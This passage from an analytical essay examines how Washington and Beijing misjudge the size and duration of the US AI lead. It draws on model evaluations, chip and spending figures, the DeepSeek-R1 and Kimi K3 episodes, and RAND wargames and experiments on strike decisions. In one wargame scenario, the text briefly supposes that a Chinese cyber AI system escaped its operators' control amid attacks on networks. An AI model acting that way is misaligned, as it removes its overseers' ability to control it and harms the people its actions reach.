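All these comparisons leave out models that developers have not released publicly, so the public can't see the full strength of either side. The US government sees more of the American side, since CAISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners. The models Washington can't test are mainly Chinese, so it is more likely to overestimate the American lead than to underestimate it. Beijing is more likely to underestimate that lead, because the models it can't test are mainly American.

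China's models may also become harder to test. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, says that Chinese laboratories seem to be moving away from open models and keeping their best ones private. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai published its own cyber scores for GLM-5.3 while holding back the weights for two weeks of safety checks. During those two weeks, outsiders could not run their own copies to check its claims.

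Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, can make a rival look closer than it is. The trained model may do well on tasks similar to the copied material but worse on unfamiliar ones, so observers who rely on tests of similar tasks will underestimate the lead. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak cyber results. Governments can also misjudge how long the lead will last. A government that mistakes copied progress for original research will underestimate the lead's duration, because it will expect China to keep advancing even if American companies block the copying. A government that ignores distillation and looks only at China's chips will overestimate it.

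Smuggled and rented chips distort forecasts of the lead, though not tests of released models. Anthropic cites a case in which American prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models in Southeast Asian data centres. American export law covered chip sales but not remote use. Analysts who count only chips legally sold to China will underestimate its computing power and overestimate how long the lead will last, much as American analysts did when they missed Soviet uranium.

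By late November the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware. An analyst who knew about the rented chips would underestimate how long the lead will last if they projected China's recent pace into a period when it had fewer of them.

Chip counts also don't measure advances in algorithms, which let developers get better results from the same hardware. If Chinese researchers find better algorithms and keep them secret, a forecast based on chips will again overestimate how long the lead will last. Anthropic argues that algorithms can't replace computing power, because developers need large numbers of chips to run the experiments that produce better algorithms. If that is right, the American advantage in chips should also produce an advantage in algorithms, and forecasts that treat the two as separate will underestimate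 the lead.

A theft of model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model, could make an estimate of the lead wrong overnight. A rival that was eight months behind could run the frontrunner's best model as soon as it had the file and enough suitable chips. The frontrunner might not notice the theft, because it would still have its own copy, and so might keep overestimating its lead. The theft alone would not speed up the rival's research. Unless the rival learned from the stolen model or stole the next one, it would start to fall behind again when the frontrunner built a better model.

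Military use is perhaps the least visible of all. Anthropic says that the Chinese armed forces are already buying commercial models, including DeepSeek's for coordinating drone swarms. It also says that a new AI capability could reach the field in weeks, whereas The Cipher Brief expects this to take years. Public model tests can't show which estimate is right. They could overstate the American military lead if China puts its models to use faster, or understate it if the United States has effective secret systems.

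Hidden models and stolen weights mainly make Washington overestimate the size of its lead, while hidden chips and algorithms make it overestimate how long the lead will last. In the one-shot strike model, overestimating the size encourages a strike and overestimating the duration discourages one. Knowing that secrecy favours China is therefore not enough to predict whether secrecy makes an American attack more likely.

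### The dispute over spending

Spending on AI is another measure of the gap. The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* describes a report from a research team affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank. Counting only capital spending by major technology companies, the team expects China to spend about one-eighth as much as the United States this year, but it considers this measure too narrow. Its broader estimate for China is $220 billion ($160 billion in capital spending and $60 billion for training and running models), about a quarter of the $840 billion it gives for the United States.

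The broader figure is a better measure of national effort because it includes spending by companies and institutions that the narrow one leaves out. But the same amount of money doesn't buy the same amount of computing power in both countries. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce only 4% as much total computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Chinese companies also use foreign chips, so the gap in the computing power available to each country is smaller than these percentages suggest. Another study Anthropic cites estimates that if the United States tightened its restrictions, it would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

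None of these ratios gives the size of the lead in months. If American spending doubled every year, for example, Chinese spending at one-eighth of the American level would match what the United States spent three years ago, and at one-quarter, two years ago. But tests of the models show a gap of months. Distillation, rented chips and efficient methods may explain some of this difference, as may the large share of American spending that goes to serving customers rather than developing better models.

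Spending is more useful for judging whether a rival can keep up. If progress continues to depend on ever larger investments, a country that spends a quarter as much as the frontrunner may struggle to keep pace, even if its current models are close. A government that thought its rival spent one-eighth as much, when the true figure was a quarter, would tend to overestimate how long its lead would last.

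### How Chinese institutions rate the American lead

Prominent Chinese experts describe a smaller gap than American testers do. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and had since come within two to three months, which he described as about one generation of models. Yu Xiaohui, former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, called Chinese models "broadly comparable" with leading foreign ones in basic capabilities.

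DeepSeek estimated the gap at three to six months, which was more cautious than Zhang's estimate. It was also longer than the two months that CAISI inferred from DeepSeek's test results, which is some evidence that the company was being candid. According to Anthropic, executives at other Chinese laboratories have said they worry that a lack of chips will make them fall further behind.

Each speaker has reasons to overstate or understate China's progress. Chinese state media have an interest in showing that American export controls don't work, and the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, has called for more public confidence in the country's AI, as The Korea Times reported. Companies that want access to American chips, or more help from Beijing, gain by stressing what they lack. These public statements are therefore weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. If those leaders do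 share Zhang's view and Washington accepts CAISI's, the two governments' estimates of the lead differ by five or six months.

### Why duration is harder to measure

Researchers can test Sacks's figure of six to nine months only as a measure of the lead's size. Several groups have examined the same Chinese models with different methods, and most of their results put the lead at between four and eight months once differences in tests and timing are taken into account.

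Measurements differ on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* treats CAISI's results as evidence that China is losing ground. In UK AISI's measurements, the cyber gap narrowed from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, while in Epoch AI's, the gap for open-weight models widened slightly.

Simple extrapolation from these figures gives very different durations. The midpoint of UK AISI's range fell from 8 months to 5.5 in about a year, and at that rate the gap would close in a little over two more years. On Epoch AI's trend, it would never close. Bloomberg Intelligence's measure of the gap fell from 9% in May to 3% after DeepSeek's September release, and a straight line through those figures would reach zero by the end of 2026. UK AISI warns against this kind of forecast because its results can't be used to predict whether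 open-weight models will match the unusually large advances in cyber skills seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April.

How long the lead lasts also depends on government policy. In May, Anthropic estimated that the American lead in model capabilities was at least several months. It argued that the United States and its allies might be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they acted against chip smuggling, offshore computing and distillation. The forecast is of how far behind China would be, not how long the lead would last. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, since the policies would hold back companies that compete with it.

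Suppose China was 8 months behind in May 2026. For the gap to reach 12 months by the start of 2028, the lower end of the forecast, Chinese developers would have to advance at 80% of the American pace over the intervening period of some 20 months. For it to reach 24 months, the upper end, they would have to advance at only 20% of that pace. The lower end looks plausible if restrictions work, but the upper end would require Chinese progress to nearly stop or American progress to accelerate much more than Chinese developers could match.

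By late November there were some signs of a slowdown in China. Tom's Hardware cited a Reuters report that Z.ai had delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best American model had 65 points and the best Chinese one 47, compared with 60 and 51 in June. But Artificial Analysis had changed its tests since then, partly in ways that lowered Chinese scores, and American companies had released stronger models. Even if the chip restrictions did slow Chinese developers, tests of today's models can't show how long Washington will keep the restrictions or how soon Chinese chips will make up for them.

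## The surprises of DeepSeek in 2025 and Kimi K3 in 2026

Two Chinese models, DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026, made many Americans think their country's AI lead was nearly over. Both times, the first reactions went further than later evidence supported.

### DeepSeek-R1

When Washington first restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, some experts thought American AI was at least three years ahead, according to Chow (2026) in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*. In 2024, before releasing its first reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, OpenAI told senior US officials that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan said this in a June 2025 talk, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

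DeepSeek released R1, its own reasoning model, on 20 January 2025, about five months after that briefing. The company claimed R1 beat OpenAI's model on several tests. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, it also claimed to have spent only $6 million on training, when American companies were spending tens of millions. Sebastian Elbaum, quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek*, thought the shortage of good chips had pushed DeepSeek's engineers to find better methods. They programmed their hardware at a low level to get around its limited bandwidth, and let the model improve by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) without human intervention.

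Investors reacted a week later, on 27 January, when US stocks lost over $1 trillion in value, according to Fortune (2025). The chip designer Nvidia alone lost almost $600 billion. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen described R1 as AI's "Sputnik moment", according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill*. The comparison may also fit in a way he didn't intend, because Sputnik led many Americans to believe in a missile gap that didn't exist.

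### Whether the agencies gave a warning

R1 is often said to have surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations because the intelligence agencies had not warned them. This claim appears in *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion piece The Cipher Brief published in early 2025. The piece names none of the surprised officials and infers from their surprise that they had not been warned, though it acknowledges that much of the agencies' work is secret. Jason Ross Arnold's essay in AI Frontiers quotes the same passage, so it adds no separate evidence.

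Better support came that summer, when Mint's *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models* (2025) quoted Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, as saying the agencies had been "caught off guard". Warner's committee sees classified work, and he had little partisan reason to criticise the agencies, since he is a Democrat and they had served a Democratic president until the day R1 came out. Mulligan said the release was jarring for the government too.

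Some people had been paying attention to DeepSeek, though. The Cipher Brief mentions reports that Pentagon employees were using its chatbot by autumn 2024. Chinese media had profiled the company since 2023, the research firm SemiAnalysis had written about it several times, and DeepSeek had published V3, another highly capable model, in December 2024. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, that for over a year his company had regarded DeepSeek as probably China's most capable developer.

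The evidence therefore points to a failure to pass on or act on information. The Soviet bomb was partly similar, because analysts had reports of the calcium shipments and explained them away. In 2025, however, an analyst could have found much of the relevant information about DeepSeek by reading the news.

### Size, duration and cost

OpenAI's estimate was roughly correct. If DeepSeek matched the company's first reasoning model five months after the briefing, its lag of about five months was within the range OpenAI had given. Mulligan said OpenAI had expected an American company to catch up first and was surprised that a Chinese one did. Her account is an employee's recollection, so the original estimate may have been less exact than it sounds now.

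R1 also didn't end the American lead. DeepSeek had matched a model that a competitor had already finished, so it was still behind whatever the competitor was building next. The Soviet Union was likewise still four years behind when it ended the American atomic monopoly. Almost two years after R1, 80,000 Hours estimated that the best Chinese models were about six months behind. People who concluded in January 2025 that China had caught up had underestimated both the size and the duration of the lead.

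The experts who spoke in 2022 of a three-year US lead greatly overestimated it if they meant how far behind China was, since Chinese models trailed by only 4 to 14 months between 2023 and 2025. If they meant how long the lead would last, their forecast has held up, because the United States was still ahead four years later.

The cost of catching up was harder to judge. Many Americans had assumed that only companies with huge numbers of advanced chips could compete. After R1, the $6 million figure made it seem that almost anyone could. Even if that figure was accurate for training one model, catching up also meant paying for staff, chips, data and failed experiments. The Japan Times (2025) reported that by June 2025, officials in Washington increasingly believed that DeepSeek's capabilities had been exaggerated and relied heavily on American technology. A senior official told reporters that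 the company had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get restricted chips.

That view suited an administration defending its export controls, but later events partly support it. When Chinese developers began to lose access to American chips and models in late 2026, some fell behind schedule. They had been able to follow closely for less money than Americans had thought possible before R1, but they still depended on the American developers they were following.

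### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. American policymakers had taken comfort from estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind, and in April CAISI had estimated that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind. The day after K3's release, Axios wrote that America's commanding lead was gone. In Arena's general comparison of text answers, K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's best public model until June. K3 also cost 40% less. Chow wrote on 22 July that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks, and quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who said, "I don’t think anybody truly knows what’s going on".

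A day later, UK AISI and CAISI published the cyber tests in which K3 did much worse than the best American models. K3 broke all the way through the simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven.

In July, K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By mid-September it was ninth, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released stronger models. Rank can exaggerate a decline like this, since one company can push a rival down three places by releasing three stronger models.

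Even so, reports of a shrinking gap continued into October. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence's measure of the gap was already down to 6% in June, before K3 appeared. It then fell to about 3%. A Bloomberg Businessweek article, published in Spanish as El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), said that K3 had practically equalled Anthropic's most advanced model. The magazine had asked seven models to build an online coffee shop. Most of the sites worked perfectly, but K3's cost $11.91 and Fable 5's cost $48.99. Because most of the models succeeded, the test could show which was cheapest but not how far apart they were in ability.

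By late November the news had reversed, and Tom's Hardware projected a gap of up to nine months. The table shows how long someone following these reports might have expected the lead to last if they drew a straight line through each new figure and an earlier one.

| Month in 2026 | New figure | Earlier figure | Implied duration of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 8 months behind | 3 years behind in October 2022 | About a year |
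| July | "Weeks", taken here as 1 month | 8 months in April | About two weeks |
| September | 3 to 6 months | 1 month in July | No end in sight |
| October | 3% gap | 6% in June | About four months |
| November | Up to 9 months | 3 to 6 months in September | No end in sight |

Nobody should forecast this way, because the figures come from different people using different tests. But a minister who reads a headline every few weeks is doing something similar, and would have changed their mind about the urgency of the race four times in eight months, even though China's pace can't have changed that much.

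The timing of releases explains some of the swings, because a developer's lag grows until its next model comes out. If each major Moonshot model is three months behind on release and a new one appears every six months, the lag grows from three months to nine between releases and averages six. Observers who measure the lag only when a model is released will underestimate the lead, and those who measure it just before the next release will overestimate it.

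The interval between major models may now lengthen. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects to need a year or more between major models if it loses all access to overseas computing power. In the same example, a 12-month interval would raise the average lag from six months to nine. Z.ai had planned to release a model of about 3 trillion parameters in November but may now have to wait until 2027, partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation. It instead released a smaller model with a new design, which it says performs as well as models three or four times the size. If that is true, the delay will matter less than it appears to.

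### Washington's responses

President Donald Trump called R1 "a wake-up call" for American industry. The National Security Council began a review, and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said DeepSeek might have stolen intellectual property (Shalal, Shepardson and Singh, *Trump's crypto tsar says IP theft possible in DeepSeek's shock rise*). The White House press secretary said the Biden administration "sat on its hands" while China developed the model, but Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025) noted that Biden had restricted China's access to advanced chips several times.

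People on different sides of the policy debate cited R1 in support of their views. Sacks said it proved that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI safety, although Trump had done so on the day R1 came out, before anyone had reacted to it. Amodei said R1 made export controls more important than ever. R1 doesn't seem to have changed which policies people wanted, even if it changed their estimates of the lead.

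After K3, US officials focused on distillation. The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. On 23 July, Bessent threatened to sanction companies whose distillation amounted to theft and to place them on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. Commerce Department officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu that month, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and made no firm commitments.

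In November, Washington introduced its strongest measure, requiring licences for data centres abroad that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese clients. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* links the timing to a scandal over the private life of Nvidia's chief executive and an alleged Chinese spy, so the rule can't be treated simply as a delayed response to K3. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, called the combined restrictions a "total lockdown" in the short term. Tencent and Alibaba executives expect Chinese developers to use more domestic chips, which could make the controls less useful later.

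These measures are all economic or legal. For R1, the one-shot strike model would also predict restraint, because people who thought China had drawn level had underrated both the size and the duration of the lead. K3 is a harder case for the model, because a government that believed the headlines about duration and the institutes' results on cyber skills would have thought it still had a large advantage in breaking into networks but very little time, the combination most likely to favour a strike.

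Governments may have shown restraint partly because they had options other than striking and waiting, the only two in the model. In its example of a frontrunner that underestimates how long its lead will last, the expected loss is 80 from waiting and 73 from striking. If export controls caused a loss of 5 but cut the chance that the rival catches up and does harm from 80% to 60%, the expected loss would be 65, lower than for either option. Governments may also have seen K3 mainly as a commercial threat, with an *H* too low to justify an attack. Restraint in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about what Washington would do if it had already used its economic measures and feared a military defeat.

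### How large a lead is enough

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argues that the size of the lead Americans want depends more on anxiety than on measurement. On a trip to Washington, several people told her that the United States should get further ahead so that it could slow down more comfortably. When she asked how far would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

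Qian thinks people discount the measured lead because they suspect that China has some other advantage, mistaking its ambitions for achievements and its resources for usable capabilities. They point to its engineers, for example, although of 100 leading Chinese-born researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. They also point to its electricity supply, which is about twice that of the United States, although power can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks.

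Her evidence that people are anxious is partly anecdotal, and some of their suspicion is reasonable because outsiders can't test China's secret models. But she is right about something the debate has missed. If an official would consider any measured lead too small, correcting the official's estimate from four months to eight won't change what the official does.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) calls for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them.

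The catch-up formula makes this limit more precise. Let the frontrunner slow to a fraction *s* of its old pace while the rival continues at *r* times that old pace. A lead of *g* months then lasts:

*T* = *g* / (*r* − *s*)

If the frontrunner slows to a fraction *s* of its old pace and a rival catches up after *T* months, the frontrunner's progress is by then (1 − *s*)*T* months later than it would have been. Suppose the lead is seven months and the frontrunner halves its pace. A rival moving at the frontrunner's old pace draws level after 14 months, by which time the slowdown has delayed the frontrunner by seven months, the size of its lead. If the rival moves 25% faster than the frontrunner's old pace, the delay is less than five months.

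According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. A lead of six to eight months is too short by that standard, so he also wants tighter chip controls, action against distillation and, eventually, coordination with China.

The rival might slow down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to cyclists riding in the leader's slipstream. They learn from American models, copy methods that American companies have already proved, and buy similar training data more cheaply. The article estimates that China is six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. In the example above, the United States could gain a full year if its slowdown reduced the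 Chinese pace to about 79% of the old American pace. This is uncertain, since Chinese developers might invest more if they saw a chance to win.

The article also considers companies holding finished models back for an extra six months of safety tests, which would give Chinese developers fewer new models to learn from. This could preserve the true lead while making it look smaller. If the Americans were seven months ahead and released their models six months later than before, a comparison of public models could suggest a lead of one month. The public might then demand an end to the slowdown even though the true lead had not narrowed.

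Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". On that view, a lead of any size is a reason to keep going.

### Who gains from a small or a large lead

American technology companies have often gained from making the lead sound small. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this argument to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would leave the United States behind China. In 2024, opponents of a California bill on AI safety testing said it would "let China take the lead on AI". Alexandr Wang, then head of the defence contractor Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Estimates for 2026 put Chinese spending at no more than a quarter of American spending,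 though the figures may not measure the same thing.

Other people benefit from a large lead. Officials can claim credit for it, companies with expensive models can use it to justify their prices, and advocates of regulation can argue that the country has time to be careful. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, focuses on catastrophic risks, so Transformer also has an interest in being sceptical about the race.

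Anthropic has reasons to stress both the size of the lead and its fragility. Its paper on 2028 says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and urges them not to squander it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. These reasons don't make Anthropic's estimate wrong, but officials should give more weight to tests by organizations that don't sell models, such as CAISI and UK AISI.

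### Secret state programmes

In 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars from the government to compete. According to Transformer, one official later decided the warning was a sales pitch. Officials couldn't check his claim by testing a model, as they could with R1 and K3, because a secret programme doesn't release one.

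Transformer also reports that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a serious state effort to build AGI would need. This is good evidence against a very large programme, but weaker evidence against a small one that used stolen model weights or borrowed time on commercial data centres. The U-2 flights could similarly have missed a few missile sites.

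R1 and K3 are also a biased sample of surprises. A rival that does better than expected announces the result and gets wide attention, but one that does worse may release nothing. If an agency had spent 2025 wrongly fearing a secret Chinese breakthrough, the public would probably not know. Two famous cases in which Americans underestimated Chinese developers therefore don't establish that American intelligence usually overestimates the US lead.

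Commercial releases also let people correct mistakes quickly. Anyone who thought K3 had erased the American lead in cyber skills could read the institutes' results within a week. After a false alarm about a secret programme, a government might have to wait years for comparable evidence, as Washington did for the satellite photographs that disproved the missile gap. In the meantime, it would have to decide whether to attack.

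## What games and experiments show about beliefs and the choice to attack

Researchers know of no attacks on a rival's AI programme, so they have asked volunteers to act out the decision whether to attack. Most of the work on AI uses exercises in which every group faces the same crisis, so it shows how people reason but not what would have changed their minds. Laboratory and survey experiments can show that, because researchers change one condition and compare the results, but their conflicts are much simpler than an AI race.

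### RAND's crisis exercises

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, players hear about a crisis, discuss their options and recommend a course of action to the US president, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser. Each session lasts two hours. By October 2025 the team had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours, according to RAND's Rich Girven. That is about 13 players a session, within the usual range of ten to 16 for the games in *Infinite Potential*, a RAND report on economic disruption. The number of simulations is now in the hundreds, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page.

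Girven describes the goal as preparedness rather than prediction. RAND picks crises that would strain a government, so the share of players who recommend drastic action does not estimate how often governments would take it.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six sessions of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players first learned from American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company wanted government support because it had passed a performance threshold it claimed was AGI.

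Players had to decide how far to believe both claims before they could say who was ahead and for how long. China might miss its 12-month target, and the company had an obvious reason to call its model AGI, because it was asking for help. Players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage.

Players who believed in such an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's threat to humanity wanted to speed up American development or counter China's progress. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

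"More aggressive" does not necessarily mean in favour of a strike. Many of the measures players discussed for helping American developers were domestic, such as investing more capital, relaxing energy regulations and giving laboratories access to classified data.

A belief in a lasting first-mover advantage is also separate from a belief about the size of the current lead. In the one-shot strike model, believing in a lasting advantage raises *H*, the harm the rival would do after catching up. In that example, a frontrunner with correct beliefs about its lead waits when *H* is 100 but would strike if *H* were above about 135. Two advisers who agree on every measurement of Chinese AI could therefore still disagree about attacking if only one of them believes a first-mover advantage would last.

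Players disagreed about how much time was left to act, but their answers depended on how they defined AGI. Someone who counts a model as AGI once it can do most office work will expect a rival to reach AGI sooner than someone who thinks it must also be able to run a factory. More intelligence about China would not settle that disagreement, because the two are forecasting different events.

Predd and colleagues observed players' beliefs rather than assigning them at random. Players who already favoured confrontation may have been more inclined to believe that AGI would be decisive. If so, changing that belief might not have changed their recommendations.

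### A Chinese lead in cyber AI

In another RAND scenario, Cyber Surprise, the United States has fallen behind in one field. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a commentary on RAND's report, describes six sessions in 2025 in which RAND analysts, outside experts and some former senior security officials played the cabinet-level committee that advises the president in emergencies.

American intelligence agencies learn that China has a new AI system, LING MAO, that can find and repair software flaws. As the system comes into use, the United States starts to lose its long-standing access to Chinese networks. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications, and others cripple systems in Taiwan. The evidence points to China but doesn't prove that its government is responsible. The AI system might have escaped its operators' control, or someone else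 might be exploiting the confusion.

Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system, or to use the access the United States still had before losing it. Others suggested an intelligence operation to acquire the model. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it" and feared a lasting change in the balance of power that could justify risking retaliation.

This reasoning matches the strike model, in which a state has more reason to act at once if it expects its chance of success to fall. The players were worried about how long their access would last, which is different from how long a lead in AI will last. A state can lose access to a rival's networks while its models are still better, or keep that access for a while after falling behind.

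In the scenario, someone was attacking American companies, and some players may also have wanted to stop or punish the attacks, whatever they believed about the balance of power. RAND could test for this motive by running the scenario without the attacks.

Players also lacked reliable intelligence about LING MAO and about how far comparable American models had progressed, so they could not estimate the gap between them. A real government could learn more about American models by testing them, as CAISI does. Assessing Chinese models would be harder, and sabotage could make it harder still. Access to a rival's networks can be used to monitor its programme as well as to damage it, and an attack would probably reveal that access and lead the rival to close it.

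### Games about the race itself

In RAND's games Two Moonshots and Cyber Surprise, players respond to a crisis that RAND has written. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (RAND, 2026) describes Breakwater, a game designed to study when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's progress. The game is also meant to show how beliefs about the path and timing of AI development affect what players do and how much risk they accept, so it is the RAND game closest to the question of misjudging how long a lead will last. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (RAND, 2025) describes Breakwater's predecessor, Tsunami, which covered the effect of AGI on relations between states more generally.

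RAND calls its findings from the early plays of Breakwater initial observations and hypotheses, and the caution is justified because a few plays can mislead. Suppose researchers ran a game like this with 12 groups, telling six that the rival would draw level in 8 months and the other six that it would take 32. Four of the groups with the short deadline attacked, and only one of the others did. Even a difference this large could be due to chance. If the deadline made no difference and the same five groups would have attacked anyway, chance alone would put at least four of them in the short-deadline half about 12% of the time.

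More players per session would not add much evidence. People in the same room hear the same arguments and influence each other, so a group of 13 is closer to one observation than to 13.

In the board game Intelligence Rising, teams play governments, such as the United States and China, and technology companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that teams playing governments sometimes turn to military action when they think they are falling behind, to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The developers have become more concerned about this over time.

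Because the rival attacks the frontrunner in that finding, it supports the fear behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction more than the idea that a frontrunner would strike to keep its lead. It also concerns states that believe they are behind, whether or not they are. However, the finding gives no rate, only "sometimes", and facilitators who run many games may remember the ones with wars better than the ones without.

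The people running the game also decide some of the consequences. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris whose 12 players included former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Because the moderator supplied that link, the session is no evidence that export controls make an invasion more likely. The American team's decision is better evidence, because the players made it themselves. They tried to slow China by economic means, as the US government has done since 2022.

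### Laboratory and survey experiments

In *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), Dominic Johnson and colleagues had volunteers lead fictional countries in a dispute over diamonds. Before playing, the volunteers predicted how they would rank against the other players. They were overconfident on average, and the more overconfident players were more likely to attack. This is the closest laboratory evidence for the claim that overestimating the size of a lead encourages attack, although the players predicted their own success at a game rather than measuring an opponent's strength.

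Johnson and colleagues measured confidence but did not create it, so something else could have caused both the confidence and the attacks. Men, for example, were more overconfident than women and attacked more. Suppose that half of a hypothetical group of 100 players are competitive by temperament. Among the competitive players, 60% predict a high rank for themselves and 60% attack. Among the others, 20% predict a high rank and 20% attack. Within each type, confidence has no effect on attacking. Even so, half of the confident players will attack, compared with a third of the rest, because a larger share of the confident players are competitive.

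Dustin Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) tested the commitment problem by having people bargain for money when one side's strength was going to change. Tingley varied how likely the bargaining was to continue. A higher chance of future rounds led to more wasteful conflict, as the theory predicts, whereas in many other games people cooperate more if they expect to meet again.

The earlier example from Powell's model shows why. The frontrunner can get 56% of the stake in every round by fighting now. If it doesn't fight, it can get at most the whole stake this round and 52% in each later one. If δ is the chance that another round follows, fighting is better when:

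0.56 > (1 − δ) + 0.52δ

This holds only if δ is above about 0.92. With an 80% chance of another round, the frontrunner takes the generous offer, but with a 95% chance it fights, because it would have to live with the worse terms for longer.

Tingley varied how much the future mattered to players who knew that power would shift. His result supports the mechanism by which a short lead could cause a war, but it does not show what happens when a frontrunner is wrong about when its lead will end.

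In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks (2013) asked people in the United States and Britain whether they would support attacking a country that was developing nuclear weapons. Respondents were less supportive when told the country was a democracy. That agrees with Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding about autocratic targets and suggests that the American public would more readily support a strike on China than on a democratic rival. But all respondents were told that the country would have its first bomb within six months. To test beliefs about duration, researchers would need to give some respondents a longer or less certain timeline.

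The table compares what people in each study believed or heard about relative strength and timing.

| Study | Information or belief about size | Information or belief about duration | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | An American company claims to have AGI | China aims for AGI in 12 months | Nothing |
| Cyber Surprise | China seems ahead in cyber AI | American access is disappearing | Nothing |
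| Johnson and colleagues | Players' predictions of their own rank | None | Neither size nor duration |
| Tingley | Known to the players | Known to the players | The chance of another round |
| Tomz and Weeks | Not the main subject | Always six months | Mainly the type of government |

None of these studies gives some players a correct estimate of a lead and others a false one. Researchers could do this by fixing the true lead in advance and telling different groups that it is larger, smaller, longer or shorter than it is. Two versions of the size and two of the duration would make four kinds of session.

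If a false estimate raised the share of groups that attack from 30% to 60%, a standard calculation suggests that researchers would need about 80 sessions to have a good chance of detecting the effect. Each session could test beliefs about both the size and the duration of the lead. Eighty sessions is a lot for one study, but it is feasible, since RAND has already run hundreds of simulations. Testing whether players are especially likely to attack when they think the lead is both large and short would take several times as many sessions. A survey could reach enough people more cheaply, though most respondents would never advise a president.

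### From players to governments

In a game, both the retaliation and the danger from the rival are imaginary, so the lack of real losses doesn't necessarily make players too willing to attack. In the strike model, halving all the losses would leave the decision unchanged. The decision changes only if players discount some losses more than others. Suppose a player with correct beliefs counts the harm from the rival at its full value of 100 but counts the costs of a strike and of retaliation at half their true size. The expected benefit of striking is 27.5 and the expected cost is 18.5, so the player attacks, while a government facing the full cost of 37 would wait.

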